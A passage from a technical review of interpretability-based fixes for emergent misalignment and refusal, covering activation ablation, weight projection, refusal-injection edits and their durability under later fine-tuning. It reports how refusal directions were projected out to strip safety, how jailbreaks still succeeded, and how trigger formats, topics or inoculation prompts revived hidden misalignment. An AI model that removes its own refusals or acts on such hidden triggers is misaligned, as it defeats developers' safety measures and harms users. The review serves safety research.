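Ablation during training does not guarantee that a model will avoid a concept. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies this problem in a two-layer linear model. Ablation holds the component along the chosen directions at exactly zero, so the model can restore the concept only outside those directions. One possible response is to recompute the directions during training. kh4dien and colleagues list the same kind of restoration as a limitation of their method.

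### The lost narrow task

Nadaf required in advance that narrow-task adherence stay within 5 percentage points of the undefended model's, but it fell by 90 points. He counts this as a failure, though not as independent evidence about the narrow task, because of how he measured adherence.

An answer on an unrelated subject counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30, and an answer about finance counts as adherent if the same score is below 50. Removing the direction raised the average score from 34 to about 93. Because scores were that high on every subject, both the misalignment and adherence rates had to fall to about zero.

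The same flaw affects Nadaf's test on good medical advice. When the subspace was removed during training, the model's adherence was a perfect 1.000, but adherence here meant scoring at least 50, which a general rise in alignment also guarantees. The random removal preserved the narrow task but hadn't changed the alignment scores, so it can't settle the question either.

The number may reflect a real loss, since giving reckless financial advice is plausibly part of the disposition that Nadaf removed. Or the removal may have taken away the model's ability to play any character. He had 120 prompts that could help distinguish these possibilities by testing whether a model can still depict a competent villain, but he did not run them, or a general capability test, on this model. The average coherence score rose from 85.9 to 96.3, which shows that the answers were fluent but is little evidence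 of what else the model could do.

Drake and Eberstadt largely avoided this problem because their narrow task was writing insecure code, which they could score separately from alignment. They removed a single persona direction in the later layers throughout a LoRA fine-tune of Qwen2.5-32B. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. The model wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random control. Training-time removal can therefore leave most of a narrow task intact, at least when the task does not itself display the persona. However, they trained only one model per condition, and the rate of misalignment was low to begin with.

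### Removing it afterwards

For the post-hoc test, Nadaf took a misaligned version of Qwen2.5-14B published by other researchers and removed the subspace from its activations as it generated answers. Misalignment fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, compared with 28.2% when he removed a random subspace. He reports a relative reduction of 36.0%, with a 95% interval from 16.6% to 51.9%. The training-time test used his own fine-tunes instead of this model, but he followed the published recipe and the starting rates were almost equal.

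Nadaf also removed the subspace at generation from a model whose misalignment came from a single steering direction, and found no misaligned answers among 2,800. The operation can therefore work completely when misalignment has only one route. This suggests that the finished model has other routes to misalignment, rather than removal at generation being a weaker operation.

Adding a direction to a model's activations often induces a behaviour more effectively than removing the direction suppresses it. When Nadaf added the leading persona direction at each layer to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned, and at least 98% were still coherent. Fine-tuning had produced less misalignment than this, yet removing the subspace from the fine-tuned model eliminated only about a third of that model's misalignment. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports a similar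 imbalance in Llama-3.3-70B for a direction that separates different ways of responding to pressure in a prompt. Adding the direction raised the rate of the behaviour from 0% to 86%, while removing it cut the natural rate by a little more than half. Removal worked better on a second set of prompts.

*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports a wider gap between intervening during training and intervening afterwards. The paper studies models that learn to produce what their training data warns against. Setting four sparse-autoencoder features to zero at generation left the unwanted behaviour at 88%, while setting them to zero during fine-tuning reduced it to 0%, with a modest loss on a coding test. The paper concludes that redundant pathways in the finished model make up for the missing features.

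A simpler explanation for the failure at generation is that the features had little influence on the behaviour. Amplifying them by a factor of two or five had no significant effect either. A control that zeroed unrelated features during training would help show whether the success at that stage depended on these particular features or on disrupting learning.

### When removal afterwards worked

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) had much more success with a finished model, also using fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. According to Nadaf, they computed a difference of means at layer 24 from a model that was already misaligned. Removing this direction at every layer reduced the model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two other fine-tunes, which had different training data and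 procedures, reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

Drake and Eberstadt also removed a direction after training, from a version of Qwen2.5-32B that they had fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Their result falls between the other two:

| | Nadaf | Soligo and colleagues | Drake and Eberstadt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Up to four directions per layer | One direction | One direction |
| Source | The original model, before fine-tuning | A misaligned model | The misaligned model itself |
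| At some layers | Layers 18, 24 and 30: 27.9% to 17.7% | Layer 24: 17% to 4% | Best band of layers: 21.4% to 9.8% |
| At all layers | Not tested | 17% to 0.25% | 21.4% to 3.1%, with less coherent answers |

Drake and Eberstadt got their drop from 21.4% to 9.8% by editing a finished model. Nadaf cites it in support of his training-time result, but it is better evidence for the post-hoc edit.

Nadaf removed up to four directions at layer 24 and more at two other layers, which reduced misalignment by about a third. Soligo and colleagues removed one direction at layer 24 alone and reduced it by about three quarters, so the number of directions can't explain Nadaf's weaker result. The choice of layers probably matters, since both of the other groups did better when they removed their direction at every layer. Nadaf's last removal was at layer 30, and many later layers could still write the component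 back. Removing his subspace at every layer might have worked better, but it might also have reduced coherence, as it did for Drake and Eberstadt. Nadaf gives no coherence figure for Soligo and colleagues' result.

The most likely explanation is the source of the direction. Nadaf's subspace captures how the original model represents a reckless speaker in text it reads. Soligo and colleagues, and Drake and Eberstadt, took their directions from models already changed by fine-tuning, so these directions could include changes absent from the original model. A subspace from the original model may be enough to block the easiest route to misalignment during training but still miss some of the routes a finished model uses.

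Differences between the fine-tunes may also explain part of the gap. Soligo and colleagues' 17% model used rank-one LoRA, while Nadaf's recipe used rank 32, which gives training more ways to change the model. But Soligo and colleagues' direction also worked well on models trained by other procedures, so the low rank can't be the whole explanation.

How well an edit works can depend heavily on the training data, even when the model and method stay the same. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tried a related edit on three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B. In each, they selected five attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, and replaced their outputs with those of the original model. Misalignment fell from 38.9% to 22.9% after training on medical advice (a 41% reduction), from 50.7% to 12.5% after financial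 advice (75%), and from 41.7% to 11.1% after sports advice (73%), with no loss of coherence. Each rate comes from only nine questions, but the spread is a reason not to treat Nadaf's 36% as typical of post-hoc edits.

Differences in scoring probably account for less of the gap. Nadaf found that one set of 700 answers could give a misalignment rate of 45.4% or 58.3%, depending on how he averaged them and whether he counted answers close to the training subject. Such choices make raw rates hard to compare across papers but are unlikely to turn a reduction of 36% into one of nearly 99%.

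Nadaf's results come from one model at one size, and all his fine-tunes used LoRA. His runs on insecure code produced at most 5.2% misaligned answers, no more than his harmless control runs. Size may matter, since Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the severity of its misalignment. Soligo and colleagues used the same base model, so their success does not show that either result would hold in another model family.

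Results also conflict on whether a direction from one fine-tune works on another. Drake and Eberstadt found that a direction from a model trained on insecure code did not remove the misalignment caused by training on medical advice. The results may differ partly because code and medical advice are less alike than the datasets Soligo and colleagues used. Directions can also appear more similar than they are. Drake and Eberstadt's directions for financial and sports advice had a cosine similarity of 0.57 (1 means identical), but this fell to 0.04 after they corrected for how a model's activations cluster along a few directions.

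Someone repairing a finished model can compute a direction from that model's own misaligned answers instead of borrowing one. Nadaf extracted his subspace before fine-tuning, to test whether the persona already existed in the original model. His post-hoc test therefore used a weaker edit than a developer with the misaligned model could have tried.

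## Editing the weights after training

Ablating activations requires software that can modify them while the model generates text. A developer can get almost the same effect by changing the weights once. The result is an ordinary model file that runs on standard software and needs no extra computation per request. Anyone who copies the file gets the edit, although they can fine-tune the model further.

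### Weight projection

A transformer keeps a running sum that starts with a list of numbers from the embedding matrix. Each layer then adds two more lists, one from its attention block and one from its MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Both blocks end by multiplying an input x by a weight matrix W and adding the product Wx to the sum.

To keep a matrix from adding anything along a direction d of length 1, a developer subtracts that part of its output:

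Wx − d(dᵀWx) = (I − ddᵀ)Wx

Here dᵀWx is the output's position along d, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The bracket doesn't depend on x, so the developer can multiply it into the matrix in advance:

W′ = (I − ddᵀ)W

This is weight projection, which amounts to ablating d from each column of W. If d = (0.6, 0.8), for example, the columns (5, 5) and (4, −3) become (0.8, −0.6) and (4, −3), just as the same activations did under ablation. Every output of W′ is a weighted sum of these new columns, and neither has a component along d, so no input can produce an output that has one.

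Projecting d out of every matrix that writes to the running sum therefore keeps the sum's component along d at 0 throughout the model, just as ablating d from the activations after every addition would. The two methods are exactly equivalent only if the edit also covers the embedding matrix and any bias terms, constants that some models add to a block's output.

Editing the weights at only a few layers does less than ablating the activations at the same layers, because ablation removes everything that has accumulated along d, including contributions from unedited matrices. Suppose three matrices have added 1, 2 and 4 along d by a certain layer, for a total of 7. Projecting d out of only the third matrix leaves 3, which remains available to every later layer. Ablating the activations at the same point would leave 0.

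### When steering can stand in for fine-tuning

Other changes to the weights match an activation edit only approximately. Changing W to W + ΔW adds ΔWx to the output for input x. A fixed steering vector could reproduce that for one input but not for all inputs, because ΔWx depends on x.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out how close the two can get. They start from the kind of MLP that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use:

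MLP(h) = W₃[φ(W₁h) ⊙ (W₂h)]

Here φ is a simple nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. They compare a small shift Δh in the block's input with small changes to its three matrices, to first order (ignoring products of small quantities). The shift produces the terms W₁Δh and W₂Δh where fine-tuning produces (ΔW₁)h and (ΔW₂)h. If these terms match, so do the effects, but a single Δh cannot always reproduce changes to two matrices at once.

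Fine-tuning also changes W₃. A shift in the block's input produces no term corresponding to that change, but a shift in its output can supply one. Adila and colleagues steer the sum at the end of each layer, which also includes the attention block's output. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% the size of the whole layer's output.

The equivalence therefore needs small changes, a shift in the right place, and a shift that can vary with the activations. In ordinary steering, the shift usually can't vary this way. Adila and colleagues instead trained a small adapter at every layer that computes a different shift for each token, using about 0.04% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning. On six benchmarks of reasoning and comprehension, with four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the adapters' average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full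 fine-tuning. With one fixed vector per layer, the average gap was 1.7 to 4.7 points. The conference abstract of *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* gives a slightly larger gap for the adapters, 0.4% to 1.5%.

Even those fixed vectors were trained with a loss, so this is not a low-compute edit. The experiment shows how much steering can express, but a difference of means will usually achieve less. None of the six benchmarks concerned safety.

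However well the vectors are trained, steering still differs from fine-tuning in some ways. Fine-tuning a layer's blocks changes only what the blocks add to the layer's input, while steering at the end of the layer changes the sum of the input and what the blocks add. Adila and colleagues found that training both at once sometimes did better than training either alone, as long as the researchers forced the two to work along different directions.

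Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, go in the opposite direction and turn a finished LoRA update into a steering vector. They multiply the update by a strength s and write the activations on a prompt x as

h(x, s) = h(x, 0) + s·h′(x, 0) + remainder

where h′ is the rate at which the activations change as the update is switched on. The remainder is at most s²/2 times a measure of how sharply that rate itself changes with s. Since h′ differs between prompts, they average it over a sample of prompts to get one fixed vector. The vector therefore has two sources of error, the curvature in the remainder and the variation between prompts.

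The variation between prompts matters most for emergent misalignment. Suppose an update moves the activations by 4 along some direction on questions about finance and by 0 on everything else. Over an even mix of the two, the average shift is 2. A fixed vector equal to that average gives finance questions half the shift they need and adds a shift of 2 to all the others, which should have none. A fixed vector is a good replacement only for an update that has much the same effect on every prompt, such as a change of tone.

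Kunda and colleagues report that their vectors control behaviour more accurately than existing steering methods. However, the vectors require a completed fine-tune for each behaviour, so developers still have to do the training.

### Adding refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, edit weights to make a model refuse more harmful requests. They compute a difference of means from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and scale it to length 1, which gives a refusal direction r. They then change every matrix that writes to the running sum:

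W′ = W + αrw̄ᵀ

where α is the strength and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. They call this rank-one safety injection, or ROSI. The edit adds α(w̄ᵀx)r to the output, and w̄ᵀx is simply the average of the numbers in Wx. Abu Shairah and colleagues intend it as a small, consistent push towards refusal, but the formula does not guarantee one. If the numbers in Wx average below zero, a positive α pushes that output away from refusal. The case for the method therefore rests on its results.

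They tested nine models that already had safety training, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Six of them refused more than 95% of plainly harmful requests before the edit, so most of the visible improvement came from the weaker models and from jailbreaks:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 81.3% to 99.5% | 99.6% to 97.7% | 89.4% to 44.6% |
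| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5% to 92.7% | 99.2% to 95.9% | 18.7% to 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4% to 99.3% | 98.6% to 91.4% | 91.8% to 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% to 100% | 100% to 99.0% | 90.7% to 36.7% |

None of the nine models lost more than 0.6 points of accuracy on MMLU. The smallest models became less helpful, with Qwen2.5-0.5B refusing about seven more harmless requests per hundred. Its score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, also fell by 4.4 points.

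Abu Shairah and colleagues also edited four Dolphin models, whose developers had fine-tuned them to comply with every request. These models refuse so rarely that the usual subtraction finds no clear refusal direction. They therefore added a system prompt telling the model to reject harmful requests, computed the direction with the prompt in place, and removed the prompt before testing. Refusals rose from 65.8% to 100% in the 8-billion-weight Llama version and from 23.5% to 46.0% in the 1-billion-weight one. When they computed the direction without the prompt, three of the four models refused less often than before the edit.

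A model's refusal rate on plainly harmful requests can be a poor guide to how well it resists jailbreaks. After the edit, the 8-billion-weight Dolphin model refused every such request, but attacks from a collection called DAN still succeeded 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%.

Abu Shairah and colleagues describe ROSI as about as robust as fine-tuning while needing far fewer resources, but their results tables don't compare it with fine-tuning. For the Dolphin models, the tables also omit an even simpler baseline, leaving the system prompt in place.

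### Editing selected components

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, do make the comparison with training. They spread the edit unevenly over the model, because they expect a few attention heads and MLP neurons to matter far more than the rest. For each component they compute a steering vector v of length 1 from the outputs of its block, then change its weight matrix by

ΔW = λvkᵀ, where k = Wᵀv ÷ |Wᵀv|

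With this choice of k, the edit multiplies the component's output along v by 1 + λ/|Wᵀv|. A positive λ amplifies that output and a negative λ shrinks it. At λ = −|Wᵀv| the factor is 0, and the edit becomes weight projection.

The strength λ depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's output on an average input:

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) ÷ (ρ(1 − α))

The two settings ρ and α control the size of the edits and how many components they affect. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, the threshold ρα is 0.2. A component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, one with g = −0.3 gets λ of about −0.33, and one with g = 0.1 is unchanged. No step requires training, though Sun and colleagues search over the settings on held-out data.

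They measured safety as the share of harmful requests a model refused under two jailbreak attacks. Utility was its average accuracy on school maths, programming and common-sense questions. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat were:

| Method | Safety | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| ITI, safest setting | 81.8% | 9.0% |
| ITI, balanced setting | 70.5% | 27.2% |
| AUSteer, safest setting | 87.5% | 16.0% |
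| AUSteer, balanced setting | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |

ITI adds vectors to selected attention heads during generation, and AUSteer scales up selected individual activations. AUSteer's safest setting nearly ties with Steer2Edit on safety, but it keeps less than half of the model's original utility, while Steer2Edit keeps about 79%. AUSteer's balanced setting keeps slightly more utility than Steer2Edit but scores 11 points lower on safety, so the better choice between those two depends on what the model is for.

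The loss of utility varied widely between models. In Llama-2-70B-Chat, safety rose from 66.6% to 97.0%, but utility fell by almost a third, from 51.8% to 35.7%. The best steering baseline reached only 79.4% safety, at 37.9% utility. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also accepts images, safety rose from 73.9% to 98.2% and utility fell by only 0.6 points. The 7-billion-weight Llama also refused 66.4% of borderline requests that were in fact safe, up from 60.1%.

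For comparison, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same examples they had used to compute the vectors. Full fine-tuning made the models refuse more attacks, but it often made them refuse ordinary requests too, and it sharply reduced Mistral-7B's utility. A rank-one LoRA had almost no effect.

The fine-tunes are weak baselines. They used only the small set of examples of the wanted behaviour, which in the safety test apparently means refusals with no ordinary helpful answers to balance them. A developer training for safety would normally mix in such answers and would rarely choose a rank-one LoRA. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the limits of fine-tuning are clearest with so little data. Their comparison makes a good case for the edit when a developer has only a few examples, but it does not show that the edit can replace a full safety fine-tune. Sun and colleagues also warn that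 weight edits can just as well weaken a model's safeguards.

### Safety that later training hides

An edit that takes little compute is more likely to restore a model's safety if the model still has its safety mechanisms. In the talk *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, Wang (2025) summed up his group's research on models that developers had trained further for reasoning: "Post-training does not erase safety, it masks it." The paper behind the talk is *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026).

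A 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 45% of the requests in JailbreakBench. Adding demonstrations of refusal to the prompt lowered this to 23%, which is the paper's first evidence that the model could still refuse. The demonstrations also lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 92% to 81%.

Li and colleagues then tried deleting some of a model's weights. They scored each weight by its size times the strength of its usual input, once on reasoning problems and once on safety data. They set to zero the weights in the top 40% for reasoning but outside the top 30% for safety. Harmful answers dropped sharply in both models they tested, while deleting a random 20% of the weights made no difference.

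This fits the idea that reasoning had masked safety, but the controls leave room for doubt. The targeted deletion could have removed 10% to 40% of the weights, so the random deletion of 20% may not match it in size. A model that has lost much of its reasoning may also be too impaired to give a useful harmful answer, and Li and colleagues do not report the pruned models' coherence or accuracy beside their rates of harmful answers. They chose the cut-offs using the pruned model's results on JailbreakBench, which they also used for testing.

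Their repair method, SafeReAct, trains LoRA adapters on every fifth layer to move the full model's activations on harmful prompts towards those of the pruned model. A second term in the loss keeps the full model's activations on reasoning problems close to their original values. Training takes 300 steps on one GPU, so SafeReAct is a light training method rather than a cheap edit in the sense used here.

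They compared it with two other fine-tuning methods. Circuit-Breaker trains a model to produce gibberish in response to harmful prompts. SafeChain uses 50,000 safe answers with written-out reasoning and costs more than ten times as much to train. Each cell gives the rate of harmful answers on JailbreakBench, then accuracy on GSM8K:

| Model | No repair | Circuit-Breaker | SafeChain | SafeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
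| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 33% / 88% | 2% / 85% | 27% / 63% | 0% / 87% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 45% / 92% | 47% / 92% | 8% / 71% | 1% / 91% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43% / 93% | 41% / 85% | 9% / 79% | 0% / 91% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-14B | 23% / 94% | 17% / 86% | 7% / 81% | 0% / 94% |

SafeReAct also worked on a medical model, where harmful answers fell from 66% to 6% and accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 77% to 74%. A small amount of targeted training thus recovered refusals that the more intensive method only partly restored. Li and colleagues did not test ROSI or a similar method on these models, so it remains unclear whether an edit without training could do the same.

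### Edits that left misalignment in place

Nadaf had much less success with weight edits against emergent misalignment. He tried three edits on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and on published misaligned versions of it. He judged them by a margin, the difference between the log-probabilities the model assigns to a prepared misaligned answer and a prepared aligned one.

In the first, he looked for a direction that carried the model's general disposition to misbehave but not its ability to write a villain when asked. He found a candidate and projected it out of six matrices. The margin for misaligned answers fell by 0.23, and the margin for portraying bad characters by 0.46. The difference between the two drops could have been chance, so there was no evidence that the edit targeted the disposition specifically.

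In the second, he took the weight changes that had made three models misaligned and subtracted the part lying in the persona subspace. Misalignment did not fall selectively in any of them. The subtracted part was only 0.3% of the weight change, so there was little to gain from removing it. A random subspace of the same size (12 of 5,120 dimensions) would contain about 0.2% on average.

In the third, Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the original model's weights and tested whether this had removed the disposition or only suppressed it. Both produce good behaviour, so reading the model's answers is not enough to tell them apart. His reconstitution test measures how hard it is to bring the bad behaviour back. He adds the persona direction to the activations of both the edited and unedited models at increasing doses, and records the dose at which the margin has risen by 4 units. If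 the edit removed the disposition, the edited model should need a larger dose and respond less to each increase. If the edit only suppressed it, the behaviour should return as easily as in the unedited model.

| Model | Direction added | Dose at which behaviour returned | Rise in margin per unit of dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Persona | 0.15 | 62.9 |
| Edited | Persona | 0.15 | 76.4 |
| Edited | Persona, extracted again from the edited model | 0.15 | 76.1 |
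| Edited | Random | Not reached | 1.1 |

The behaviour returned at the same dose, and the edited model responded about 21% more strongly. Nadaf also repeated the extraction on the edited model to check whether the disposition had moved to a new direction. About 97% of the direction he recovered lay inside the subspace he had cleared.

Weight projection changes only the matrices it edits, which largely explains this last figure. Nadaf edited the two writing matrices at only three of the 48 layers, or 6 matrices out of 96. The other 90 could still write along the persona directions, and many of them are in layers before the first edited one.

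The dose test is also especially hard for this kind of edit to pass. Projection changes what a matrix writes, but the test adds its vector directly to the running sum, and later layers still respond to it as before. Even projecting all 96 matrices might fail the test, although the finished model would no longer write along those directions by itself. To pass, an edit would probably have to change how later layers respond to the direction. Failing the test shows that the model still has the means to produce the behaviour, which matters if an attacker can reach the activations or retrain the weights. It is weaker evidence about how the model would behave in ordinary use.

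Nadaf limits how far he generalizes from his failed edits. All three used the same set of directions, found in the activations and applied unchanged to the weights, so he counts their agreement as one geometric fact rather than three independent results. These directions overlap with the misaligned weight change only about as much as chance would predict. The change is concentrated in other directions, which he restricted during training but never edited afterwards. He also generated no answers from the edited models, so he judged them by margins alone.

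A wider edit with a better direction might work. Soligo and colleagues removed nearly all of a model's misalignment by taking a direction from a misaligned model and ablating it at every layer. Projecting the same direction out of every matrix that writes to the residual stream should have nearly the same effect. Nadaf got a negative result with a narrow edit in a poorly chosen basis, but did not test this stronger version.

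### Looking for a subspace unique to safety

An edit would be safest if the directions it changed had no other purpose. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion weights (*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025). They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and ranked the directions of the difference by size. Earlier researchers had treated the largest of these as a safety subspace.

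They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on maths problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay in the supposed safety subspace. This part improved maths more than an equally large random part did, and it also made the harmful model more harmful. Any change within this subspace seems to have a large effect on behaviour, good or bad.

In a second experiment, which resembled a repair a developer might attempt, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then removed the subspace from the resulting weight change. Harmfulness and maths ability fell together. Removing the subspace reduced maths ability more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. Among the weight changes from safety, harmful and maths training, the safety and harmful changes were never the most similar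 pair. The activations for harmful and harmless prompts occupied overlapping regions.

These findings conflict with the view of Abu Shairah and colleagues that the refusal direction is largely separate from what a model needs for knowledge and reasoning. The conflict comes partly from the size of the interventions. ROSI adds a push along a single direction, which can produce refusals even if the model also uses that direction for other things. Ponkshe and colleagues removed between 1% and 99% of the available directions, which is far more likely to damage other abilities. Steer2Edit's loss of utility ranged from 0.6 points in one model to 16 in another, which suggests that how much refusal overlaps with other abilities also depends on the model.

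Ranking the directions by size also limits the search. Tests of the largest directions would miss one that matters a great deal for safety but accounts for little of the total weight change.

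## Whether the fix lasts

A model given a post-hoc edit and one given a training-time intervention can score the same in testing but behave differently later. The difference may appear when someone fine-tunes the model again for an unrelated purpose, or when users write prompts very different from the test questions. Researchers have studied both situations, but they have rarely compared the two kinds of fix directly.

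### Ordinary fine-tuning after a weight edit

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built steering into the weights of five open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on ordinary data. They made two separate edits. One was weight projection, which removed the refusal direction fully from three Llama models and partly from the other two. The other made answers shorter by amplifying a "brevity" direction d:

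W′ = W + a·ddᵀW

where a is the strength. This multiplies whatever the matrix already writes along d by 1 + a.

They then trained each edited model in two ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They estimate that about 0.1% of these answers are refusals, or roughly 260 examples. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes its own answers and a separate reward model scores them. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused:

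| Model | Unedited | Edited | Edited, then supervised fine-tuning | Edited, then RLHF | Unedited, then supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 98% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | 79% |

On average, the edit lost 69% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning and 2% after RLHF. Glass and colleagues count SOLAR as a complete reversal because its refusal rate returned to its starting level. But the same fine-tuning raised the unedited SOLAR's refusal rate to 79%, so the edit was still suppressing some refusals.

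The brevity edit held up better. It cut the average answer from 108 tokens to 61, and the average was 69 after supervised fine-tuning and 59 after RLHF. After supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models stayed brief, but SOLAR returned to its original length. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference between the two edits to the training data, which contains some refusals but little that rewards long answers. They did not test this directly by varying the number of refusals in the data.

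The contrast between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF is weak evidence about the two methods themselves, because the RLHF runs used different data, fewer steps and a learning rate ten times lower. An edited model that almost never refuses also produces few refusals for the reward model to score highly.

### How the edit survives when the behaviour doesn't

The refusals returned even though fine-tuning barely moved the weights back towards their original values. Glass and colleagues measured how much of each weight update pointed in that direction. Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run, and 0.09% on average.

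Fine-tuning can make an edited matrix write along the refusal direction again without undoing the edit. Suppose a matrix takes two inputs, and originally wrote 4 along that direction for each unit of the first input and 0 for the second. The edit changes this pattern from (4, 0) to (0, 0). If fine-tuning then changes it to (0, 0.1), the matrix writes along the direction in response to the second input, but its original response to the first has not returned. The real updates were similar. They changed what the edited matrices wrote along the refusal or brevity direction about three times as much as along a random direction, but the change was almost at right angles to the original pattern (a cosine similarity of 0.071 in the fully projected models).

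Fine-tuning also changes every other weight in the model. Other components can learn to produce refusals along different directions, or later layers can learn to respond to a fainter signal. Glass and colleagues think the models compensated for the edit, but they did not identify how. They also did not remove the refusal direction a second time to see whether the refusals stopped again. If they did, a developer could repeat the same edit after each fine-tune; otherwise, the developer would first have to find a new direction.

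*BLOCK-EM* reports a similar result for a training-time method, where misalignment came back even though the penalised features stayed suppressed. Nadaf's reconstitution test also showed that a model can retain the ability to produce a behaviour after a weight edit. So a developer can't confirm that a fix still works by checking that it is still in the weights, and has to test the behaviour again.

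*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) studied knowledge edits, which change a single fact in a model. The edits shifted activations slightly, mostly from the edited layer onwards, while fine-tuning caused a larger shift across more layers. Fine-tuning can therefore outweigh an edit's effect even if the edited weights have barely changed.

The refusal result is limited evidence about safety fixes for two reasons. First, the edit removed a safety behaviour, and fine-tuning restored it. An edit that suppresses a bad trait faces the same risk only if the later data reinforces that trait, and ordinary data may do so less often than it reinforces refusals. Second, Glass and colleagues did not include a comparison model trained to comply or to be brief. Their study shows that an embedded edit can fade, but a trained-in behaviour might have faded just as much.

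### Models that misbehave only in context

A fix can also fail without any further training if the test questions miss the situations in which the model misbehaves. Dubiński and colleagues tested three training-time methods against emergent misalignment for this problem. All three produced models that showed little or no misalignment on the eight standard questions. But when the prompt resembled the training data, the models gave misaligned answers on subjects unrelated to that data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment.

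**Diluting the bad data.** They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They then asked the standard questions twice, once as usual and once with a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string:

| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, usual prompt | GPT-4o, Python prompt | GPT-4.1, usual prompt | GPT-4.1, Python prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
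| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Training on a mix with only 5% insecure code still produced some misalignment under the Python prompt. Cutting the share of bad data from 90% to 20% hardly reduced the misalignment rate in GPT-4o.

The trigger can be a topic instead of a format. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, the model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

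Fine-tuning on good data afterwards worked much better than dilution. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the Python prompt, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The original GPT-4o gave none. The remaining rate is about a fiftieth of what dilution left at the 20% mix.

Dubiński and colleagues used inoculation prompting, which requests bad behaviour during training, when they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model behaved well on the standard questions when it had no system prompt. With harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", it gave substantial numbers of misaligned answers. These harmless prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

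The Hitler-persona experiment produced the most extreme case. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions in the trigger format. Inoculation brought this close to zero in most runs, but repeating the inoculation prompt at test time raised it to almost 100%. An instruction with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in many answers. With a second, differently worded inoculation prompt, only prompts very close to it revived the persona.

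Inoculation left less misalignment when the training data was closer to what the model would have written itself. After inoculated training on false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 was misaligned under the training prompt 11.6% of the time if it had written the answers, and 21.6% if another model had. Using such data did not help every model. Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts and writes out its reasoning. But those tests did not include the inoculation prompt, so they would not have detected misalignment triggered by that prompt.

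Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lowers the loss both by shifting the model's general behaviour and by teaching habits tied to particular cues, such as code templates. Their three methods reduce the general shift but can leave the habits. One of the three, mixing in safe data, was also the most dependable defence in *In-Training Defenses*, so this finding weakens one of the better results for training-time methods.

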